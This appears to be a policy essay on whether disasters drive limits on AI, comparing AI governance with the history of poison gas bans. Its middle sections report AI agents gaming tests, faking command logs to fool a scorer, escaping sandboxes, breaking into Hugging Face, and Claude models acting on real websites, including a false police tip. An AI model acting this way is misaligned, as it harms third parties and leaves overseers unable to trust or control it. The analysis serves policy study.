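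Only some of these bans were anticipatory. No European government ran a general social scoring system, and legislators were reacting mostly to reports about China. But they had seen an American company, Clearview AI, collect billions of images of faces from the internet before they banned the practice. Police forces valued live facial recognition in public places, so member states won exceptions to that ban for cases such as terrorist threats and missing people.

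The Act also comes closest to regulating development. It presumes that a model poses "systemic" risks if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties, which began in August 2025, govern how a company builds a large model but do not cap its size or forbid its training.

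### The calls of 2025

On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced a Global Call for AI Red Lines as leaders gathered at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed, including ten Nobel laureates and the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, and to enforce the agreement. The organisers suggested examples, including control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and systems that copy themselves without permission. They left the choice to governments, which made the call easier to sign but postponed the hardest argument, over what to prohibit.

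A month later the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and more radical statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Its signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. The statement later passed 100,000 signatures. In 2023 the same institute had asked laboratories to pause work on models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and none did.

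By early December 2026 no government had prohibited superintelligence, and governments had not agreed on the red lines, which were due in less than four weeks. The voluntary commitments that followed the incidents of summer 2026 met neither demand. The calls may still have made a ban more respectable to propose. Norm entrepreneurs usually need many years to persuade governments, and the people behind these calls had had little more than one.

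| Text | Legal force | Limit on use | Limit on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW decision, 2026 | Undecided | None yet | None |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Voluntary | General principles | General principles |
| Summit declarations, 2023–26 | Voluntary | None specific | None specific |
| Company promises at Seoul, 2024 | Voluntary | Yes, each company sets its own | Yes, each company sets its own |
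| US–China statement, 2024 | Voluntary | Yes, nuclear decisions | None |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Binding on parties once in force | General duties | General duties, research largely exempt |
| EU AI Act | Binding in the EU | Specific bans | Safety duties, but no ban |
| Red lines call, 2025 | None; a proposal | Proposed | Proposed |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | None; a proposal | None | Proposed ban |

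Governments have found it easier to ban uses of AI because they can still keep the technology, much as they kept their chemical weapons after the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned their use. A ban on use suits a practice such as social scoring, which harms people only when someone carries it out. It helps less against a model that might escape its developers' control, because the danger could begin during training or testing.

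## July to December 2026: AI incidents and the commitments that followed

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. OpenAI did not plan to release the model that led the attack, so rules about how customers use AI would not have prevented it. OpenAI called the incident a warning shot, and over the next five months companies and governments announced a series of measures. The second half of 2026 is therefore a direct test of whether a small disaster can produce AI restraint.

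### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, with fewer safeguards than its public products, could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the agents on isolated virtual computers and meant each to work alone.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, began leaving messages for one another, and reached the internet. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 per cent were among those 198.

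Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the grader would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's grader did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

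The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Three days later, OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its systems and traced it to the same agents. It admitted its part on 21 July. An OpenAI team had seen agents passing messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know this, and testing resumed.

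Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI without pay and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could delete non-public information from their report, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They did not examine OpenAI's response or the agents' later break-in to its own research computers, so the public has only the company's account of both.

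### Two readings of the attack

OpenAI described the attack as a warning shot "for us and for the world". Some security experts thought this gave the AI too much credit. "It's not gone rogue," Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. He thought the agent had cheated to do what it was asked. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*, quotes Cris Thomas of the security firm Semgrep, who blamed the people who designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running after the warning signs.

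Both men may be right, and the attack could still be a warning shot, because careless handling of a dangerous technology is also dangerous. Their disagreement matters more for the remedy. If the cause was carelessness, stricter procedures and lawsuits might be enough. If developers can't reliably stop capable agents from doing such things, the case for limiting what developers build is stronger.

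Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, leans towards the more alarming view. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That figure is an impression, but she also gives a more concrete reason to think the next incident might be harder to detect. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had made the record show one command while they ran another. These were small trials meant to fool the automatic scorer, and the agents made little effort to hide from people. If agents did make that effort, people might never discover the incident.

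A serious objection to waiting for a warning shot is that people may not recognize it promptly. Anyone with a detector could find the fallout from Chernobyl, whatever the Soviet government said. In July, people discovered what the agents had done only after OpenAI had missed the significance of the first round of activity and the second had gone on for more than a week.

### Incidents at Anthropic

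The attack led Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, to search its own records. Fortune (2026) reported that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which its Claude models had reached the open internet and broken into real systems. In August it found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened in tests built by one partner, which had left them connected to the internet by mistake. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

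On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another case, from a test in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

On 9 October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder behaviour, such as getting around restrictions on data and submitting sensitive forms on real websites, some of them run by federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the harm minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. In one case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about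 an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it almost three months later, when Anthropic told them.

These cases did far less harm than the attack on Hugging Face, and without that attack Anthropic might not have looked for them. So the clearest early effect of the July incident was that companies searched harder and disclosed more.

### Why earlier incidents changed so little

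AI systems had already taken part in more harmful attacks. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) recounts several:

- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful operations. Congress held one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing.
- Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims.
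- In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a test environment and posted on public web pages. The passage was deep inside a 244-page document.

The Mexican thefts harmed far more people than the break-in at Hugging Face, but American politicians hardly reacted to them. As with the gas attacks in Yemen and Halabja, the amount of harm does not explain the response.

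The article suggests that the July incident drew attention because the companies said publicly that it mattered. It also makes a better story, since software escaping from a laboratory is a familiar plot. There may be other reasons. People directed the attacks in Mexico, so they looked like ordinary crime with a new tool, whereas nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI was also an American company that American officials could summon or sue. The article concedes that the agents' discovery of a previously unknown flaw made the case more serious.

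If publicity from the developer matters this much, then whether a real incident serves as a warning shot depends partly on how the company presents it. The company can also choose to say less, and often has good commercial reasons to.

### What the companies changed

A measure adopted after the July incident is more likely to have been a response to it if the people responsible named the incident as their reason. The companies did so for their own safety measures. OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards in response to the attack and, separately, because of the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. It delayed some training, isolated its tests more strictly and spent more computing power on monitoring what models write as they reason. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that detects attempts to escape a test, blocks them and alerts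 a person.

Both companies also slowed some releases or paused some training, though Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that "neither is stopping". AI companies had adopted the mild word "pacing" and signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, was in Washington in July to argue for the quick release of his latest model while Americans were still learning about the attack.

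On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, September 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The complaint was about the companies' response to AI's dangers, not about any incident. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

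The suit may fail, but it shows why companies would find it hard to agree on joint restraint, even if a shock had persuaded them all that it was needed. Governments can impose a common limit without that legal risk.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because the administration had just told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers of oversight: controls on the most advanced models, internal monitoring, independent audits and supervision by company boards. The Accord is "morally binding", meaning that it has no legal force.

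*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make it possible to check whether a company has kept its promises, which was impossible with most earlier summit declarations. But the Accord doesn't limit what the companies may build.

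The evidence that the July attack caused the Accord is mixed. One of its promises, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), is to protect against unintended access to systems, which closely matches what happened to Hugging Face. But Trump had already signed an order on 2 June that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking him to publish that framework in September. Since the administration was working on voluntary oversight before the attack, the attack probably changed what the companies promised more than whether they promised anything.

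The signatories' stated reasons were broader. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. It also reports that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice-President JD Vance preferred working with the companies to regulating them. The same event promoted building data centres rapidly. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

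### State lawsuits and bills in Congress

Other American officials did name the attack. On 3 August the leaders of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity called Altman in for a briefing about it. The same day fifteen Republican state attorneys general called the attack "unprecedented and alarming" and told OpenAI to preserve its records.

California went furthest, suing OpenAI on 16 November and alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The lawsuit is the best-documented link between the incident and a government's action because the attack is the subject of the complaint. If California wins, other developers will have a financial reason to be more careful, but the case relies on existing laws and can't produce an international rule. The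 United States similarly dealt with Three Mile Island at home, and no treaty followed.

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December, and none had become law. Transformer (December 2026) compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in other ways:

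| Proposal | Distinctive features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies; developers liable for unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

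The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act fits the attack on Hugging Face so closely that the drafters very likely had such cases in mind. The act would also be the first of the measures described here to let a government restrain development itself, though most of it would not take effect for 18 months. But Congress had considered similar ideas before the attack. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit advanced models for government evaluation before deploying them. The attack may have won such bills more supporters.

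### The United States and China

International reactions were weaker. On 2 September, six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the G20 group of large economies published *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens by promising a new era of industry. At the same meeting, all members, including China and Russia, endorsed non-binding principles that favour light regulation and discourage new regulatory agencies.

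The United States and China agreed on something more specific. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) had described the two countries as drifting apart in July. After a September summit, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

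The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the duty to report nuclear accidents that governments accepted after Chernobyl. A government that sees foreign agents in its networks might want to ask quickly whether someone sent them, so the summer's events gave both sides a practical reason to agree. That does not prove the attack produced the channel, since the presidents' summit also had to deal with the two countries' other disputes.

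Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and that in China's account, AI should be "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements after the talks.

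Shenzhen looks more like a continuation of earlier diplomacy than a response to the summer's incidents, because the July attack had nothing to do with military decisions and Biden and Xi had already said something similar about nuclear weapons in 2024. After Chernobyl, governments wrote two conventions in about the time between OpenAI's disclosure and early December, but in 2026 they had no equivalent of the IAEA to turn to.

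### Europe's ban on nudification apps

Public outrage had a clearer effect in the European Union, which acted on a different harm. On 2 December 2026, the EU began to apply a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude ones. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse (European Commission, December 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*).

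In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act, which did not include a ban on these apps. From late December, users of the social network X used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and sometimes children in pictures, and the results appeared publicly. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026, and the Commission opened an investigation later that month. The European Parliament and the member governments then added the ban to the package.

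Here legislators changed an existing text soon after a scandal about the practice they prohibited, which is much better evidence of cause than timing alone. But this is not a simple case of harm producing law, because fake nude images had already upset people for years. In 2023, more than twenty girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that such pictures of them were circulating. In December 2025, shortly before the Grok scandal, Britain also announced its own plan for a ban. The scandal added scale and a famous product whose owner people could blame.

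The ban was also easy to pass because the practice had visible victims, very few companies would defend it, and legislators could add it to an existing list of prohibitions. The ban regulates only a use of AI. The same package postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). So legislators acted on the practice that had angered people and delayed rules that few voters had heard of.

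### Cryptography: holding back before any harm

OpenAI and Anthropic showed in December that developers can also hold something back before anyone is harmed. Their AI systems had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages, and the companies told the American government. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Digg, December 2026, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*).

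The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December did not announce a pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

This restraint did not require a disaster, but several things made it easier than usual. Security researchers have long expected one another to warn those who can fix a flaw before publishing it, so the companies were following an old norm, much as the delegates of 1925 could claim to be repeating an old rule. The companies also kept the knowledge and continued the research. A government agency was pressing them too, although it did not get everything it had reportedly asked for.

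The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (December 2026) accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, secrecy gives people time to replace weak systems, and its benefit depends on how quickly they do so.

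## Does the history of gas carry over to AI?

By December 2026 no binding international agreement limited how companies develop AI. Some people who want such an agreement expect governments to accept one only after a disaster. Others think waiting for a disaster would be a serious mistake. Both groups appeal to history, so it matters how closely AI resembles gas.

### The case for expecting a crisis

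Chatham House argues that talks on AI stall because of governments' interests, not a lack of warnings. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it sees no need to bind them by treaty. China cannot accept inspectors who would see its companies' model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Most other countries want access to the technology more than rules for it. A crisis could change these calculations by leaving less time for decisions and making inaction look worse than cooperation.

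Three crises led to different responses. In 2008 banks failed in all the major economies at about the same time. Central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to respond, and governments later tightened the rules on how much capital banks must hold. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry, which locked files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganised its cyber defences, but almost nothing changed internationally because no institution was responsible for the problem. Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, yet most governments improvised their own responses.

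Chatham House concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when nobody can dispute what happened, all the major powers suffer equally, people trust the experts, and a coordinating body already exists. The condition of equal suffering would be hard to meet with AI, because a failure would probably hurt one country first, and its rivals could treat it as that country's problem. Chatham House also warns that the opportunity to make rules passes quickly, and that countries left out of the negotiations have rules imposed on them, as poorer countries did after 2008. It therefore recommends that governments draft treaties in advance, with a fixed core and parts they can adapt to whatever goes wrong.

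This advice is sensible whether or not a crisis comes, but the evidence for the larger claim is weaker. The researchers studied three crises and no agreements reached without one, so their cases cannot show that foresight rarely produces lasting regimes. Their best example of a treaty drafted in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of refrigerant gases that warm the climate. They attribute its adoption to political agreement that took years to form, and they mention no disaster. A defender of the claim can reply that governments only had to extend the Montreal Protocol, which they had already joined, whereas no comparable treaty on AI exists.

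### The case against waiting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people may ignore warnings. They recall that around 2010, some people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models later did both in laboratory tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". Each incident looked artificial or minor, and people had already heard of similar behavior by the time the next one occurred.

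The reaction to the Hugging Face attack in 2026 counts against the strongest version of this claim. Companies, prosecutors and members of Congress all responded, but they did not set a lasting limit on development.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to learn the wrong lesson from an AI disaster. They think a superintelligence would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could survive, so any disaster people survive will come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used such a system to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the world needed better AI to defend itself. After Covid-19, governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although scientists had not ruled out a laboratory leak. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States overthrew Iraq's government, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to.

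But the Iraq example also suggests how a disaster could help. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that politicians who already favoured a ban on superintelligence might use a small AI disaster to get one. They and Chatham House therefore agree that a crisis helps people who have prepared for it, but disagree about whether governments can be persuaded to accept binding limits before a crisis happens.

Another argument is that AI developers learn less from accidents than engineers do. After a fire killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967, NASA could identify the probable faults and redesign the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause. This is partly fair. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked out why the agents had attacked from their messages and written reasoning,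 but a developer can know a model's motive without knowing how to remove it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also of MIRI, argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a warning could come too late. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained such a model, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as the training. Delay also gives governments time to build secret data centres. The argument gives governments a persuasive reason to act early, but it does not explain how to make them want to. It also depends on how likely an unrecoverable disaster is. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task.

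Lena Trabucco, a law scholar at the University of Copenhagen, argues in an essay for the Hoover Institution that law should anticipate a catastrophe rather than follow it. Her history of gas does not support this very well, because she credits the gas clouds at Ypres with motivating the Geneva Protocol. Price argues more convincingly that the promise of 1899, though broken, gave the diplomats of the 1920s a rule to restate. But they had time to repair that rule because the world had survived its failure. An early treaty on AI would be useful in the same way only if people could recover from the first serious breach.

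### How AI differs from gas

Scharre and Lamberth judge the prospects for limiting a weapon by whether a limit is desirable and feasible. Desirability weighs the weapon's military value against how horrible people think it is, including any threat it poses to political stability. Feasibility depends on whether governments can draw a clear line, obey it, and check that others obey it, and whether the limit can succeed with only a few countries taking part.

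By these criteria, gas was fairly easy to restrict. Armies could fight without it, masks protected against much of it, and people already thought it horrible. AI is useful for almost everything an army does, from sorting intelligence to steering drones. Scharre and Lamberth think governments probably can't ban all military AI but might restrict particular uses. Trabucco adds that efforts to ban a technology usually fail once it becomes central to military power.

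Superintelligence is harder to compare with gas because its military value depends on whether its owner could control it. A government might see it as the most valuable weapon ever made if it expected to stay in control, but would otherwise have no reason to want it. Gas posed a smaller control problem, since a change of wind could blow it back over the soldiers who had released it, but armies reduced that risk by putting gas in shells. The case for a ban on superintelligence therefore depends heavily on persuading governments that developers will not find a similar fix in time.

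Civilian use is a larger obstacle for AI than it was for chemicals. Weapons were a small and embarrassing part of the chemical industry's trade, so companies could support a ban and keep their main business. The leading AI companies' main business is their most capable general models. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows civilian use by judging a chemical by its purpose, which works because chlorine is safe when a waterworks uses it as intended. That test would not be enough for an AI model its developer could not control, because the model could be dangerous even if the developer meant well.

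Gas has always been easier to define than AI. In 1899 delegates struggled with the words "sole object", but soldiers knew when they had been gassed. Governments still disagree about the definition of an autonomous weapon, although their experts accepted a common one in September 2026. Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They propose limiting training computation instead of testing for superintelligence, because nobody could safely test whether a system met that definition.

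The injuries from gas were also easy to recognise, whereas AI causes many different harms, and the most visible are not the ones that most worry advocates of a halt. The European Union banned nudification apps after people saw what the apps did to women and children, but a ban on superintelligence would have to be justified by a harm that has not happened.

For now, limits on AI would need fewer countries to agree than the ban on gas did. Any country with a chemical industry could make gas, and the Convention needed almost every government to join. Only the United States and China lead in developing the most capable AI models. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the Americans stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. An agreement between the two would therefore gain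 some time, but other countries would eventually have to join.

The greatest difference is speed. Governments took 98 years to get from the first ban on gas shells to a treaty with inspectors. METR (November 2026) reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubles about every 3.6 months. These are mostly software tasks, and nobody knows how long the trend will last. If it held for two years, the time governments have given themselves to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, the tasks would become about a hundred times longer. Even after Chernobyl, when governments already had guidelines and an agency, they needed five months to adopt two modest conventions.

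For about sixty years of the slow history of gas, governments had a workable definition but were unwilling to use it, so that history does not prove that a treaty must take as long. It does suggest that the technical work on AI limits needs to be finished before governments become willing to use it.

### Counting chips instead of chemicals

A chemical inspector can compare the tonnes a company bought with the tonnes in its tanks, but Trabucco points out that algorithms leave few physical traces. People who want to limit AI therefore propose to count the machines that run it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, would have limited the computation behind advanced AI, using principles borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

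Chips are a good thing to count because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. China has a growing supply chain of its own, but nobody can make these chips in a small laboratory, where a chemist might make a nerve agent.

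Chips are harder to monitor than chemicals. Once a company has turned thiodiglycol into ink, that thiodiglycol can't become mustard gas, but the same chip can be used to answer customers' questions today and train a forbidden model tomorrow. Scher and colleagues therefore want continuous monitoring instead of occasional visits. Inspectors and cameras would watch the buildings, and instruments would measure power use and network traffic. Operators would declare their computing jobs, and inspectors would rerun some of them to check that the results match. Slow connections between chips could also help, because chips must exchange data much faster to train a large model than to run one.

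Some of these methods are immature. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that reliable controls built into the chips would take two to five years to develop. Until then, either inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to stay off.

Scharre and Lamberth write that in such checks, the openness that reassures a rival can also reveal a country's weaknesses. Chemical inspectors handle this problem with managed access, and the MIRI draft would similarly forbid inspectors to take data away. But an AI company has more to lose from an inspection than an ink maker does, because anyone who copied a model's weights would have the whole product. This helps explain the Chinese objection that Chatham House reports.

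### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets its main limits by the number of calculations in a training run:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, or use more than 10<sup>23</sup> to train an existing model further.
- Training with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> calculations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only approved techniques.
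- Anyone may train below 10<sup>22</sup> without asking.

The limit is severe. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risks only if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, ten times the limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The paper compares the limit with the Washington naval treaty of 1922, under which the powers scrapped warships they already had, but the limit would let people keep using existing models.

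Within 120 days, governments would have to find every group of AI chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a monitored building. The threshold of sixteen is based on the training limits. Running at half speed, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second, so they would reach 10<sup>22</sup> calculations in about a week but need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A hobbyist could therefore train a small model without permission, while a secret group of chips that size would be too slow to be worth using.

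The draft borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention but differs from it in important ways:

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who governs | Council of 41 members | The United States and China at first |
| Main test | What the owner intends | Amount of computation and type of research |
| Routine checks | Visits of a few days | Continuous monitoring |
| Challenge inspection | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object | Needs the agreement of the whole council |
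| Leaving | 90 days' notice | 12 months' notice, and the country gives up its large chip clusters |
| Response to a serious breach | Collective measures, referral to the United Nations | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force as a last resort |

### Objections to the draft

The rule on challenge inspections looks like the worst flaw in MIRI's draft. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes an inspection hard to block, but under MIRI's rule the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. To make up for this in part, both governments would keep spying on each other and agree not to interfere with each other's satellites, but intelligence agencies may not learn what is happening inside a building.

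Small groups of chips may also be hard to detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find data centres with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Their proposed limit is sixteen, so they would rely on sales records, police work and whistleblowers, to whom they would offer asylum.

The gap also becomes more dangerous as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after two years a run of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations would achieve what used to take nine times as many. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in abilities. A limit on computation alone would therefore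 miss the main source of progress.

This is why the draft also restricts research. It would forbid people to conduct, fund, publish or teach work that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Officials would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. The authors say that such restrictions are normally a bad idea but see no alternative. They think enforcement is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, but concede that a few people with ordinary computers might escape notice. The research ban is probably the most necessary part of the draft and the hardest to verify. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no equivalent, since it lets chemists study even nerve agents for medicine and protection.

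Some critics would say that tracking chips and researchers gives governments tools of repression. Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, which would concentrate power more. This answer is strong if superintelligence is close and controllable. If it is far off, people would live under surveillance for decades to prevent something that was not imminent.

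The provisions on force carry another risk. If a government has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, the draft lets it sabotage or bomb a data centre, as Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. The draft forbids governments to use this power as a pretext for conquest, and the council would review each attack. But the council acts by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a judgment against itself. Both also have nuclear weapons, so neither could safely bomb the other, and the threat would mainly restrain weaker countries.

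The 2025 draft also relies on an outdated assumption, that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) report in *TasteVal* that Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on eight research tasks. Inspectors would now also have to check what people ask finished models to do, which Scher and colleagues expected to be harder and perhaps impossible.

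The paper acknowledges that governments do not currently want such an agreement. It proposes a slower path, in which the United States and China would first promise not to start cyberattacks with AI on power grids or hospitals. They would then exchange confidential reports on powerful systems and notify each other of large training runs, and would agree to binding limits only after testing ways to check them. The early steps, which resemble the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow more than the Chemical Weapons Convention, would be useful even if no treaty followed.

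### Whether a disaster would restrain AI or speed it up

After the gas attack at Ypres, the other armies took up gas, and Hiroshima made the Soviet Union more determined to build a bomb. Chernobyl and the ozone hole led to restraint instead, probably because they harmed people without giving any country an advantage that others wanted to match.

The effect of an AI disaster may therefore depend on whether people see it as a rival's success or a loss of control. If one country used AI to cripple another's power grid, the victim would want better AI for defence and retaliation. If drones that choose their own targets won a battle, other armies would copy them. A system that turned on the company or government running it would give people a stronger reason for restraint. Agents did break into OpenAI's own research computers in the July 2026 incident, but the White House event that September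 promoted faster construction of data centres as well as producing safety promises.

Even an accident could have mixed effects on restraint, because an AI that escapes its developers' control also shows how capable it is. A government might decide that it needs such a system before its rivals learn to control one, or it might use a rival's pause to catch up.

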